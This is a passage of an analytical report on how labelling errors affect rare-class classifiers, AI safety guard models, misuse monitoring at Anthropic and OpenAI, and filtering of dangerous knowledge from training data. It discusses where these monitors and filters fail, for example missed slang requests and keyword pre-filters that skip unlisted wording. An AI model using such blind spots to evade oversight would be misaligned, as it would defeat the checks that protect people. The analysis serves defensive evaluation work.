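*Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, uses a simpler method. For each batch of 128 images, it measures how often CLIP's prediction from the class names agrees with the recorded label. If agreement is low, the network is trained partly on CLIP's probabilities; otherwise it is trained on the recorded labels alone. The tests used ratios of 10 and 100 and error rates of up to 60%.

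One of the larger gains came on CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 100 and 60% of the labels in each class moved to one other class. The accuracy of a network already adjusted for class size rose from 63.1% to 74.7%. But CLIP reaches 87.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on these labels, so ignoring them would have been the best choice here. In this test, the most common label for every class is wrong. When the same share of wrong labels was spread evenly over the classes, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.2%, which is higher than CLIP alone.

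All three methods depend on having many classes. With only "dangerous" and "harmless", the probability of one class determines the probability of the other, so TABASCO's first measure adds nothing to the ordinary loss. A shortlist of two classes includes every possible answer, so it rules nothing out. The text-guided method would probably never turn its guidance on, because a text equivalent of CLIP would classify nearly every conversation as "harmless" and match the recorded labels about 99% of the time.

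The idea of consulting an outside model carries over, because the model supplies information that, according to the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, no algorithm can get from the noisy labels alone. But an outside model that wrongly called even 1% of harmless conversations dangerous would add about 100,000 false alarms if it relabelled everything. Using the model only to sort the 10,899 labelled positives is much safer, because at the same error rate about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms would remain.

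### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise*, add label errors deliberately instead of removing them. The most accurate classifier tends to ignore a rare class, so they relabel some negatives as positive to move the decision boundary. They first train a classifier on the original data. The chance that they flip a negative's label depends on how many standard deviations its predicted probability of being positive lies above the average for negatives. They then train again on the altered labels.

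If negatives at the boundary have a chance ρ of being flipped, the cutoff on the true probability falls from 50% to

(1/2 − ρ) / (1 − ρ),

which is 17% when ρ is 40%. A team with accurate probabilities could lower the cutoff to 17% directly and leave the labels alone. The method is more useful when a network's probabilities for rare classes are too poor for that.

Flipping a few labels can have a large effect. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 100, adding 65 wrong labels to an existing method raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26% to 35% but lowered it on the largest classes from 62% to 56%. Overall accuracy rose by less than two points, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies grew from 5% to 10%. On handwritten digits with a ratio of 200, overall accuracy rose from 90% to 95%. Hu and colleagues also tested 32 smaller tabular datasets with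 ratios from 1.8 to 50, and their method ranked first on average for two measures that emphasise the rare class.

These flips are false alarms close to the boundary, which also did little harm in the halfspace model. But the method assumes that the original labels are correct. In the running example, the rare class already has eleven wrong labels for every correct one, and a classifier trained on those labels would choose which labels to flip next. If annotators often mistake chemistry questions for dangerous ones, chemistry questions would be among the first candidates for flipping.

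### How close the benchmarks come to 1 in 10,000

The running example has a ratio of 9,999, while the long-tailed tests described here mostly use ratios of 10 to 100, and the highest is 200. Some classes in these tests make up a smaller share of the data than the ratios suggest. At a ratio of 100, the smallest class in CIFAR-100 is about one image in 2,200, but only because the remaining images are split among 99 other classes.

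Contamination in these tests can be as high as in the running example. With 60% of labels replaced at random, about 97% of the labels in that smallest class are wrong. But these tests, like the long-tailed experiments in the previous section, score methods on images in which every class is equally common, so false alarms lower a method's score only slightly. Starting from CLIP also makes the task easier, because CLIP already classifies about 60% of the images in the rarest classes correctly before further training.

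Tests with two classes can be milder still. *Robust-GBDT* (2023) adds noise to such datasets by moving a share of the rare class's labels to the common class, then moving an equal number of labels the other way. In the running example, a noise level of 10% would move 100 labels in each direction. Contamination would be 10% and f 0.001%, a hundredth of the assumed rate. Good results in this set-up therefore don't show that a method can handle the problem that makes rare classes difficult.

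None of these experiments shows that automatic cleaning works at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The clothing class in which 89% of labels were wrong suggests that many methods would fail.

### Having people recheck the rare class

Automatic cleaning fails on rare classes because they have so few examples, but the small number also makes it practical for people to check the labels by hand. The running example has only 10,899 labelled positives, about 0.1% of the data. One person spending a minute on each could reread them all in about 180 hours. At the same pace, checking every label of a class that makes up half the data would take decades.

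The reviewers don't need to be perfect. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms and wrongly reject 10% of the dangerous conversations, about 810 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones remain, so contamination falls from 92% to 11%. Small-loss selection left 74 dangerous conversations and 825 harmless ones in the bad case above.

Reviewers who make the same mistakes as the original annotators will confirm the wrong labels on the chemistry questions. A written policy with examples of harmless chemistry would help more than a second opinion from the same pool of annotators.

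The missed positives are harder to find, since random checks of the unflagged conversations would turn up only about one in 100,000. Automatic methods can help by narrowing down what people read. In the chemistry example, confident learning identified 13,600 conversations labelled harmless as possible errors. Deleting them would ruin the labels on chemistry, but a reviewer who read them all would find the 100 missed dangerous conversations, one in every 136, and leave the other labels unchanged.

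This search finds missed conversations only if the model classifies them as dangerous, so it would not find the slang requests that annotators always mark as harmless.

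## Classifiers that detect rare dangerous requests

Companies that run chatbots screen conversations with classifiers, often called guard models or guardrails. Developers train and test these classifiers on separate sets of labelled text, and both sets contain labelling errors. These errors affect what a classifier learns from the training set and limit how well the test set can measure its performance.

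### Where the labels come from

People supply some of the labels. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish guard model partly on 6,885 texts that volunteers had annotated more than 60,000 times, about nine times each. They added public datasets whose publishers each used their own definitions. One of these, BAN-PL, records moderators' decisions, not whether a text contains harmful language.

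Other models supply a growing share of the labels. For *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 sorted the unsafe training examples into kinds of harm, and the paper calls these labels weakly supervised. A newer type of detector, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reads a written policy each time it is used, so changing the policy doesn't require new training labels. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that classifiers trained on large, high-quality labelled datasets can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex or subtle risks.

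Developers also create synthetic examples. The guard model *Shieldstral* (2026) has about 54 million training examples, of which 4.4 million are synthetic. A language model rewrote safe texts to break one of the rules in a detailed list of harms. Each label records what the model was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote. When Górski and colleagues generated sexual content this way, 12 of the outputs were refusals. They removed the refusals, but a team that didn't check would have trained on 12 harmless texts labelled as harmful. For self-harm, the provider's content filter blocked about 90% of their generation requests, so they made 200 examples from sentence templates instead. Those labels are probably right, but a detector learns less from 200 sentences based on a few templates than it would from 200 real requests.

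With all these sources, errors tend to fall on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. For example, a thriller writer might ask how a character could poison a rival, or a security student might ask how a well-known computer virus spread. Both requests use the vocabulary of a dangerous request, but their context makes them harmless. An annotator may not see that context, and a keyword search ignores it.

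Some requests have no correct label until someone chooses a policy. *Shieldstral* points out that the same text can be fine on a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental health platform. Merging datasets that follow different policies therefore produces contradictory labels, even if every annotator was careful. The guard model Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for such cases. Most benchmarks have only two labels, so Zaratiana and colleagues had to convert other models' three-way verdicts before scoring them, and a model's score can depend on whether "controversial" counts as safe or harmful.

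### A third of the unsafe labels overturned

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) measured how far the labels in public AI safety datasets differ from a more careful reading. They collected 48,218 texts from public datasets and private company data, covering toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). They then had a stronger "teacher" model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge each text again and explain its reasoning.

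The teacher changed 20.9% of the labels, moving 9,738 texts from unsafe to safe and only 341 from safe to unsafe. The class sizes in the final dataset suggest that about 30,500 texts were originally labeled unsafe, so the teacher changed 32% of the unsafe labels but only 2% of the safe ones.

If the teacher is right, contamination was 32% and the false-alarm label rate f was 36%, about 360 times the rate in the running example. People collect texts for safety datasets largely because the texts look harmful, so f can be 36% among the harmless ones in these datasets and still be 0.1% or less over all traffic.

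Avinash and colleagues blame keyword-based labels and cite controlled studies in which ignoring context led to wrong labels for about 5% of posts. The gap between 5% and 21% could mean that keyword labels are much worse than labels from people who merely lack context, or that the teacher is more lenient than the original annotators. The team checked samples of the teacher's changes by hand, so gross mistakes are unlikely, but most of the changes remain unverified.

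The team was more cautious with images. The teacher disagreed with 2,104 unsafe labels, but the team kept them all to avoid losing genuine examples, and accepted only changes from safe to unsafe. As a result, the teacher had classified about 28% of the unsafe images in the final dataset as safe. *Shieldstral* similarly filters image violations less strictly than the plentiful harmless examples. This approach avoids deleting the rare class, which is the worst failure of automatic cleaning, but leaves most of the false alarms in place.

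According to *Shieldstral*, many publicly available safety datasets contain both safe examples labelled dangerous and dangerous examples labelled safe. Its developers remove any text example whose label conflicts with a language model's verdict. Unlike relabelling, removal can't introduce new wrong labels, but it tends to discard difficult examples. If the language model wrongly considers poisoning scenes in fiction dangerous, this filter will discard the scenes correctly labelled safe and keep those wrongly labelled dangerous.

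### Test sets made of positives

Most safety benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic does. Without this enrichment, a test set of a few thousand texts would contain hardly any positives. Enrichment works well for measuring recall, but it makes precision look much better than it will be in use.

The Polish benchmark Gadzi Język is an extreme case, with 97% of its 520 prompts in the category "crime". Many papers summarise a detector's performance with the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Górski and colleagues calculate that a program that flagged every input as crime and nothing else would score 0.91 on this benchmark when all categories are pooled.

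The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on the share of positives. This is how one with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would score:

| Share of positives | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99.8% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.004 |

Such a benchmark also gives very little information about the false-positive rate, because only about 16 of the 520 prompts are not about crime. A detector that flagged none of those 16 could still have a false-positive rate as high as 17%.

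Choosing a cutoff on an enriched set does more direct harm. If nearly every example is positive, lowering the cutoff raises recall and barely reduces precision, so the best cutoff for the benchmark is very low. When Górski and colleagues set the cutoff on Gadzi Język, their detector flagged *every* safe input as crime. They also report results after resetting it on a more balanced set, which made the detector usable but reduced its recall on hostile prompts. About 61% of the texts in that set are still harmful.

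The same applies to the usual default threshold of 0.5, above which *Shieldstral* and *GLiGuard* both flag a text. If a detector has learned accurate probabilities from equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a score of 0.5 means a text is equally typical of both. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the actual probability that such a text is harmful is 0.01%.

Testing on real traffic is the obvious alternative, but it requires many prompts. Sójka's developers also tested their Polish guard model, which Górski and colleagues compare with their own, on 3,000 prompts from users. That is enough to estimate a rough false-positive rate, but if 1 in 10,000 prompts is dangerous, a sample of that size would contain 0.3 dangerous prompts on average.

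Górski and colleagues also found that 899 of the 900 texts in another benchmark, PL-Guard, had leaked into their training data, so they excluded the benchmark. Leaks are worse when the labels are noisy, because a detector that has memorised a wrong label is scored as correct for repeating it.

### Self-assessment at Anthropic

Anthropic monitors misuse of its Claude models partly by having the model assess each conversation right after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the assessment as a short record of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

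Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* adds that the system has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June and doesn't block anything by itself.

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but what it means for reviewers depends on the base rate. Taking the 78% and the 1% at face value, 10 million conversations would produce these flags at three illustrative base rates:

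| Base rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78,000 | 99,000 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 7,800 | 99,900 | 7.2% |
| 0.01% | 780 | 99,990 | 0.77% |

In the last row, reviewers would read about 129 flagged conversations for each harmful one. Broad categories of misuse are probably more common than 1 in 10,000, and requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are probably rarer, so a single precision figure for all kinds of harm would mean little.

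When dangerous requests are very rare, higher recall does little to improve precision. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, describes tests on four sizes of model. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. The largest model would therefore miss far fewer dangerous requests, but at a base rate of 0.01%, precision would rise only from 0.16% to 0.95%. For half the flags to be correct at 78% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0078%.

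The 78% was also measured against another classifier's labels, so it isn't recall as this report defines it. Suppose that classifier had the error rates of the running example. It would flag 10,899 conversations, 900 of them dangerous, and a detector that agreed with 78% of its flags would miss about 2,400 of them. Those 2,400 could include all 900 dangerous conversations or none of them. The detector probably agrees more often on dangerous conversations, as the 94% for high-priority conversations suggests, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone how many it catches.

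Some apparent false positives may be real harm that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Even so, precision can't exceed about 1% at a base rate of 0.01%, because there are only 1,000 dangerous conversations and roughly 100,000 flags.

The training labels come from a model too. According to the Chinese report, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to learn from. A second stage of training then rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to the stronger model's. Claude therefore learns the stronger model's consistent mistakes. If the classifier used as the reference in testing makes the same mistakes, the test will count them as correct.

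In the report, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and recall on the missing category hardly fell. For fraud, it stayed at 80% to over 90%. A large language model has already learned about fraud in its general training, so it needs far fewer labelled examples than the simple classifiers that the sample-size results apply to. However, it may not recognise a danger that its general training barely covers.

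### Precision checked by reviewers

A team that can't trust a benchmark's precision can measure precision directly, by having people review what the detector flags in real use. OpenAI did some of this for a classifier that looks for new images of child sexual abuse, and described the evaluation in the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

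Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, on images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. The flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags gives 1.9 times the precision.

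OpenAI's partners also tested the classifier on their own platforms. Reviewers at one partner, fal, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That figure reflects the real base rate and mixture of lookalikes, so a benchmark can't provide it. At another partner, invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The ban rate is harder to interpret because a ban depends on the platform's rules as well as on whether the flag was right.

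The 72% precision is specific to one platform and one cutoff. If abuse images were ten times rarer on another platform and nothing else changed, precision there would be about 20%, so each organisation has to measure its own. It can do this by reviewing the content the classifier flags. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organisation gets the classifier only if it has a way to review flagged content and report it.

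Reviewing flagged material doesn't show what a classifier misses. *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* says that OpenAI's human experts review material only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse. Recall has to be measured on known positives. For this classifier, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit organisation, gave access to data from past cases.

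*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these tests the classifier caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high. Reviewing flagged images would not have revealed this gap, because missed images don't lower precision.

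The case data contain only abuse that someone has already discovered, so if past detection missed some kinds of image more than others, the test will under-represent those kinds too. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the gap will carry over to real use only if the test set is realistic. They also praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their detectors do better or worse.

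### What noisy test labels can certify

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". For a rare class, a tiny share of wrong test labels can make such a claim impossible to check.

Take a test set of 100,000 conversations labelled harmless, of which 100 are really dangerous. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.05% flags about 50 of the 99,900 harmless ones. If it also catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, the test counts those as false positives too, and the measured rate is 140 in 100,000, or 0.14%. The test therefore penalises a detector for finding dangers:

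| Detector | True false-positive rate | Mislabelled dangers caught | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Weak | 0.05% | 40 of 100 | 0.09% |
| Good | 0.05% | 90 of 100 | 0.14% |
| Perfect | 0% | 100 of 100 | 0.10% |

Even though the test labels are 99.9% accurate, a company that required a measured rate below 0.1% would accept the weak detector and reject the other two that catch any dangerous requests.

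Teams sometimes skip labelling and treat a random sample of ordinary traffic as harmless. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains about 10 dangerous ones, so even a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.01%. That error is acceptable when the false-positive rate only needs to stay below 1%, but it is too large when the rate needs to reach the 0.0078% calculated above.

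Wrong labels among the test positives similarly limit the recall a perfect detector can score. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test conversations labelled dangerous are harmless. A perfect detector flags the other 950 and scores 95%. A detector that scores 99% must have flagged at least 40 of the 50 harmless ones, probably because it learned the same mistakes as the annotators. If a test set had the 32% contamination that the teacher found in the *Protect* data, a perfect detector would score 68%, and any detector that scored higher would have flagged some harmless conversations.

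The false-positive rate is fairly easy to correct. In the first example, a reviewer can reread the 140 flagged conversations in an afternoon, find the 90 that are dangerous and correct the rate to 0.05%. But the reviewer shouldn't simply add those 90 to the test positives, because the detector caught all of them, while the 10 it missed are still labelled negative. If the test set had 100 correctly labelled positives, adding the 90 would raise measured recall from 90% to 95% without any change in the detector. For the same reason, a team comparing two detectors should reread everything that either one flags. If it checks only one detector's flags, that detector will have an unfair advantage.

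When a model does the grading, its errors need to be measured too. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic also recommends checking AI graders against human experts and stating the statistical uncertainty. For a rare class, most of the items checked have to be negatives, for the same reason as when correcting a count.

### Ranking for human review

Low precision matters less if someone reads the conversation before acting on a flag. Many systems use the detector's score only to decide what people read first. OpenAI's image classifier produces scores for this purpose, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes a Google tool that assigns each image or video a review priority. Self-assessment also gives a priority score.

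Ranking the flags by a priority score works well for one part of the problem, because a ranking doesn't need accurate probabilities. Given enough data, flat noise in the training labels leaves the correct order unchanged. If the score put all 780 dangerous conversations in the top tenth of the 100,770 flags, reviewers who read only that tenth would find about one dangerous conversation in every 13 flags, instead of one in 129.

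Reviewers read only the top of the list, which is also where the harmless lookalikes are. Suppose a detector ranks the 15,000 harmless chemistry questions from the running example above the 1,000 dangerous conversations, and everything else below both. Its AUC is 99.85%, but a team that reads the top 2,000 conversations will find only harmless chemistry questions. For this use, precision among the first few thousand results is a far better measure than AUC.

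The reviewers' verdicts can then correct the labels. A few hundred verdicts of "harmless" on chemistry questions give the detector labels where it most needs them. Reviewers can correct the labels of requests that the detector ranks near the bottom, such as those in unfamiliar slang, only if they also read a sample of low-ranked conversations.

### Several checks in a row

A second way to raise precision is to pass flagged conversations to a more accurate detector. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only the flagged ones to a classifier that uses more. The first classifier can have a higher false alarm rate because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

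How much precision improves depends on whether the two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose the first catches 95% of the dangerous conversations in the running example and flags 5% of the harmless ones, about 500,000. The second catches 90% of the dangerous conversations that reach it. If it screened all traffic, it would flag 0.1% of the harmless conversations, about 10,000.

| Overlap between their false alarms | Dangers flagged by both | False alarms by both | Precision |
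|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Complete | 855 | 9,999 | 7.9% |

If the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, the first removes 95% of the second's false alarms. If the first wrongly flags every request that the second wrongly flags, it removes none of them, and precision is slightly worse than the 8.3% the second would achieve alone. The system still uses much less compute, since the second classifier, which is the more compute-intensive one, processes only a twentieth of the traffic.

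Two classifiers trained on labels from the same source are likely to be closer to the second row. Multiplying 5% by 0.1% to get the combined rate assumes the first row.

Some systems combine checks the other way round. *GLiGuard* labels a prompt unsafe if either its safety verdict or its harm category indicates harm. This rule can only add flags, which helps recall but includes the false alarms from both checks. It suits a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful better than it suits traffic where one in 10,000 is.

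A further check helps most if it draws on different information. To find known abuse images, platforms compare each upload's digital fingerprint with those of verified material, a comparison that doesn't depend on a classifier's judgement. For conversations, the customer's other activity can help. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. In one investigation, the system detected more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer.

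Pooling works because one person's misuse tends to continue while random false alarms are scattered. Consider customers who each have 50 conversations a day, and a rule that five flags in a day trigger a review. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an ordinary customer reaches five flags about once in 7,000 days. A customer with 20 harmful conversations a day would reach it practically every day, at a recall of 78%. (For larger customers the rule has to allow for volume, since 10,000 harmless conversations a day produce about 100 false flags.)

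A security course is an exception to this rule. If the detector flags 20% of the students' harmless questions, the course will reach five flags on 98% of days and will look much like a criminal group. Pooling makes these concentrated errors more conspicuous instead of removing them. But it also lets a reviewer read one day's flags together and see that they come from a class working through the same exercises, which no single conversation would show.

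## Filtering rare dangerous material out of training text

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous amount of text. Developers who don't want a model to know how to make a nerve agent can try to remove text on the subject before training. They use classifiers much like those that screen live traffic, and these make similar mistakes, but the consequences are different.

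When a detector trains on noisy labels, many correct labels on similar requests can outweigh one that wrongly marks a dangerous request "harmless". A language model trains on the filtered text but not on the filter's labels, so it learns from any dangerous document the filter misses, just as it would have without a filter. Removing 99 similar documents doesn't cancel the effect of the hundredth, because nothing in the remaining text contradicts it.

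If the conversations in the running example were training text and developers removed everything labelled dangerous, they would discard 900 dangerous conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, and leave 100 dangerous ones in. The false alarms made the count eleven times too high, but here they would remove only 0.1% of the harmless text. The main problem would be the 100 missed conversations, which hardly affected the count.

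In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of imperfect filtering with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the model quickly became better at predicting Spanish.

Their alternative keeps the Spanish text but sets aside a small part of the network for it. Text labelled Spanish can change only that part, which the developers delete after training. Spanish stories without a label mostly change the same part, because the network already uses it for Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model learned about as much from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from 1 million. Correct labels can therefore make up for missing ones, much as in the dilution argument. But the unwanted subject made up at least 3.7% of the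 text in these tests, and the method may not work when there are few correctly labelled examples.

### Random errors in a medical filter

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how random labelling errors affect a filter. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead and tried to leave related subjects such as biology intact. In some runs they removed whole documents, and in others they kept the documents but stopped the model from learning the medical tokens in them.

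A filter's effect can be measured as a slowdown in compute. If a model trained on filtered text predicts medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with a hundredth of the compute, the slowdown is 100. For the largest models tested, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with the stronger form of token filtering.

To simulate a worse classifier, they took the labels from their best token classifier, which was 89% accurate, and flipped a random share r of them in both directions. Since flipping a wrong label makes it right, the new error rate is

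error rate = 1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r = 0.11 + 0.78r.

They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The slowdown fell as a power law of the error rate, so each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor. Going from 11% to 22% error therefore reduces the slowdown by the same proportion as going from 22% to 44%, although the first step requires flipping 14% of the labels and the second another 28%. A small increase in error does the most harm when the filter is good and makes little difference once the filter is bad.

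Image classifiers trained on partly random labels show the opposite pattern, suffering little harm until the wrong labels nearly outnumber the correct ones. The difference makes sense if a filter's effect depends on how much unwanted text gets through. Letting through another percentage point doubles the amount of unwanted text in the training data if 1% was already getting through, but adds only a fortieth if 40% was.

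The curve starts at an error rate of 11%, so it doesn't show how much a nearly perfect filter would achieve. The 11% is also approximate, because Rathi and Radford measured it against another program's labels, which contain errors too.

### Removing more text than necessary

When a classifier is inaccurate, Rathi and Radford propose removing everything that scores above a very low threshold. This removes nearly all the medical text and much of the other text, but a large enough model can still learn its other skills from what is left. In their tests, lower thresholds made models worse at everything, but also brought them closer to the desired combination of poor medical and good general performance as model size grew.

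Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report results for a similar medical filter that removes whole documents. The threshold with the best balance of precision and recall left 15% of the medical documents in the training text. Removing 99% of the medical documents required discarding a fifth of all tokens, and more than half of the discarded documents were not medical. The model's loss hardly changed on general text, but on biology questions it rose about a quarter to a third as much as it did on medical questions. Most of the false positives were presumably documents that resemble medical ones, since content-dependent errors tend to occur on similar text.

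These figures imply that about 9% of the text was medical and that the filter wrongly removed about 12% of the rest. If the same error rates held in the running example, where 0.01% of conversations are dangerous, the filter would remove 990 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations along with 1.2 million harmless ones. Its precision would be 0.08%, which would make it useless as a detector. It might still be acceptable as a filter, because losing 12% of the harmless text matters little unless the losses are concentrated in one subject.

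False alarms matter much more if developers use the removed text to train against the unwanted knowledge. Every 50 training steps, Glarou and Jaggi added a step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Retraining their largest model to match an unfiltered one then took 2.1 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. Training against a harmless document would damage a wanted skill, so they used a high threshold, with a precision of 94% and a recall of only 51%. At that threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged about one in 300 non-medical documents. To reach the same precision and recall at a base rate of 0.01%, it could wrongly flag only one in 300,000.

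Lowering the classifier's threshold also can't catch dangerous text that the classifier never examines. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for knowledge related to biological threats. To save compute, the filter first checks documents against a keyword list and sends only those with several listed terms to a classifier. About 92% of documents stay in the training text based on the keyword check alone. These would include a dangerous document that uses unlisted words.

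### Training the filter on weak labels

A more accurate classifier would reduce the need for a low threshold, but training one requires labeled examples. Rathi and Radford tested how accurate classifiers are when those labels come from a weaker model. They trained a small classifier, used it to label new text, and trained a much larger classifier on the results. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small one when trained on token labels, but consistently less accurate when trained on document labels.

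They also tried giving every token the label of the sentence or document that contained it. Classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse than those trained on individually labelled tokens, and the models trained on the filtered text differed by a similarly small amount.

One possible reason is the number of labels. The full training set for classifiers had 8.2 million tokens but only 128,000 documents, so errors on individual tokens have far more chance to average out. This is the dilution argument applied to ordinary classifier training, and it covers the labels that train the filter, not the documents that the finished filter misses.

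### Tolerance of junk text

Developers also filter training text for quality, but there is good evidence that large models don't need this filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on versions of the sample cleaned with five standard filters. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text when they were trained for long enough.

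They then tested the effect of deliberately adding junk text. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better when they added documents with the words in random order, even with twice as much shuffled text as original text. Strings of random letters did some harm, but less to larger models. For the whole archive, they estimate that unfiltered text would become the better choice once training used about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as the largest training run they cite.

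These results concern average performance, measured as loss on three large collections of ordinary text and as scores on easy question sets. A rare subject barely affects such averages. Suppose 0.01% of the test text is dangerous and the model learns it well enough to cut its loss there by 1.5. The average loss then falls by 0.00015, which is too little to notice when the best model in the main experiment had a loss of 3.37. Even if someone noticed the fall, it would count as an improvement.

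Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models can process bad text in components that don't interact with those for good text, and they prove that a very simple network behaves this way. If large models do too, bad text doesn't harm their other skills, but they still learn what it contains. Filters for dangerous knowledge are meant to prevent that learning.

Mohri and colleagues' theory of when filtering helps resembles the dilution argument. It treats a model's answer as a weighted vote among similar passages in the training text, so filtering helps little if most of those passages are already correct. In a small check of web pages on four academic subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. They accept that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages said it was Copenhagen. But correct instructions for making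 a nerve agent are dangerous because they are correct, and other pages don't outvote them.

### Unsafe images at different doses

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, varied the amount of unwanted material directly. They trained the same image generator on seven datasets and gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them written to elicit unsafe images. They used a classifier called LlavaGuard to label images as safe or unsafe in both the training data and the output.

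| Training images | Unsafe training images | Share unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

The first unsafe images did the most harm, as in the medical experiment. Raising the share of unsafe images from 0% to 1.2% added about four percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Three other classifiers gave different totals but much the same pattern.

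Diluting the same 96,000 unsafe images in a training set of 7.9 million images instead of 1 million led to fewer unsafe outputs. Every version of the generator trained for the same number of steps, so reducing the share of unsafe images also reduced how often the generator was trained on them. To separate the two effects, Friedrich and colleagues trained one version with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. This doubled its exposure to unsafe images, but the share of its outputs that were unsafe stayed at about 18 to 19%.

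A larger dataset doesn't bring this benefit if developers collect it the same way and filter it with the same miss rate, because the unsafe share stays the same. When 1.2% of the images were unsafe, the results of training on 1 million and 7.9 million images differed by no more than chance could explain.

With ordinary prompts, only about 1% of outputs were unsafe, whatever the training data. Standard measures of image quality didn't change either. A developer who checked only these two things would have concluded that the unsafe training images were harmless. Someone who judged a language model by its average loss could make the same mistake.

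The known unsafe images can't explain most of the unsafe outputs, since 16.6% of outputs were unsafe even with none of those images in the training set. Friedrich and colleagues checked whether missed labels were responsible by removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged, about 15% of the supposedly clean set. The rate fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the generator can combine safe elements into unsafe images. That seems likely, although any unsafe images that all four classifiers missed would have stayed in the training set.

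The increase also depended on the type of image. Weapons and drugs made up 38% of the unsafe training images in the original dataset but accounted for less than one point of the four-point increase, while nudity made up 28% and accounted for nearly two points. A filter's overall miss rate therefore poorly predicts how much harm the missed images do.

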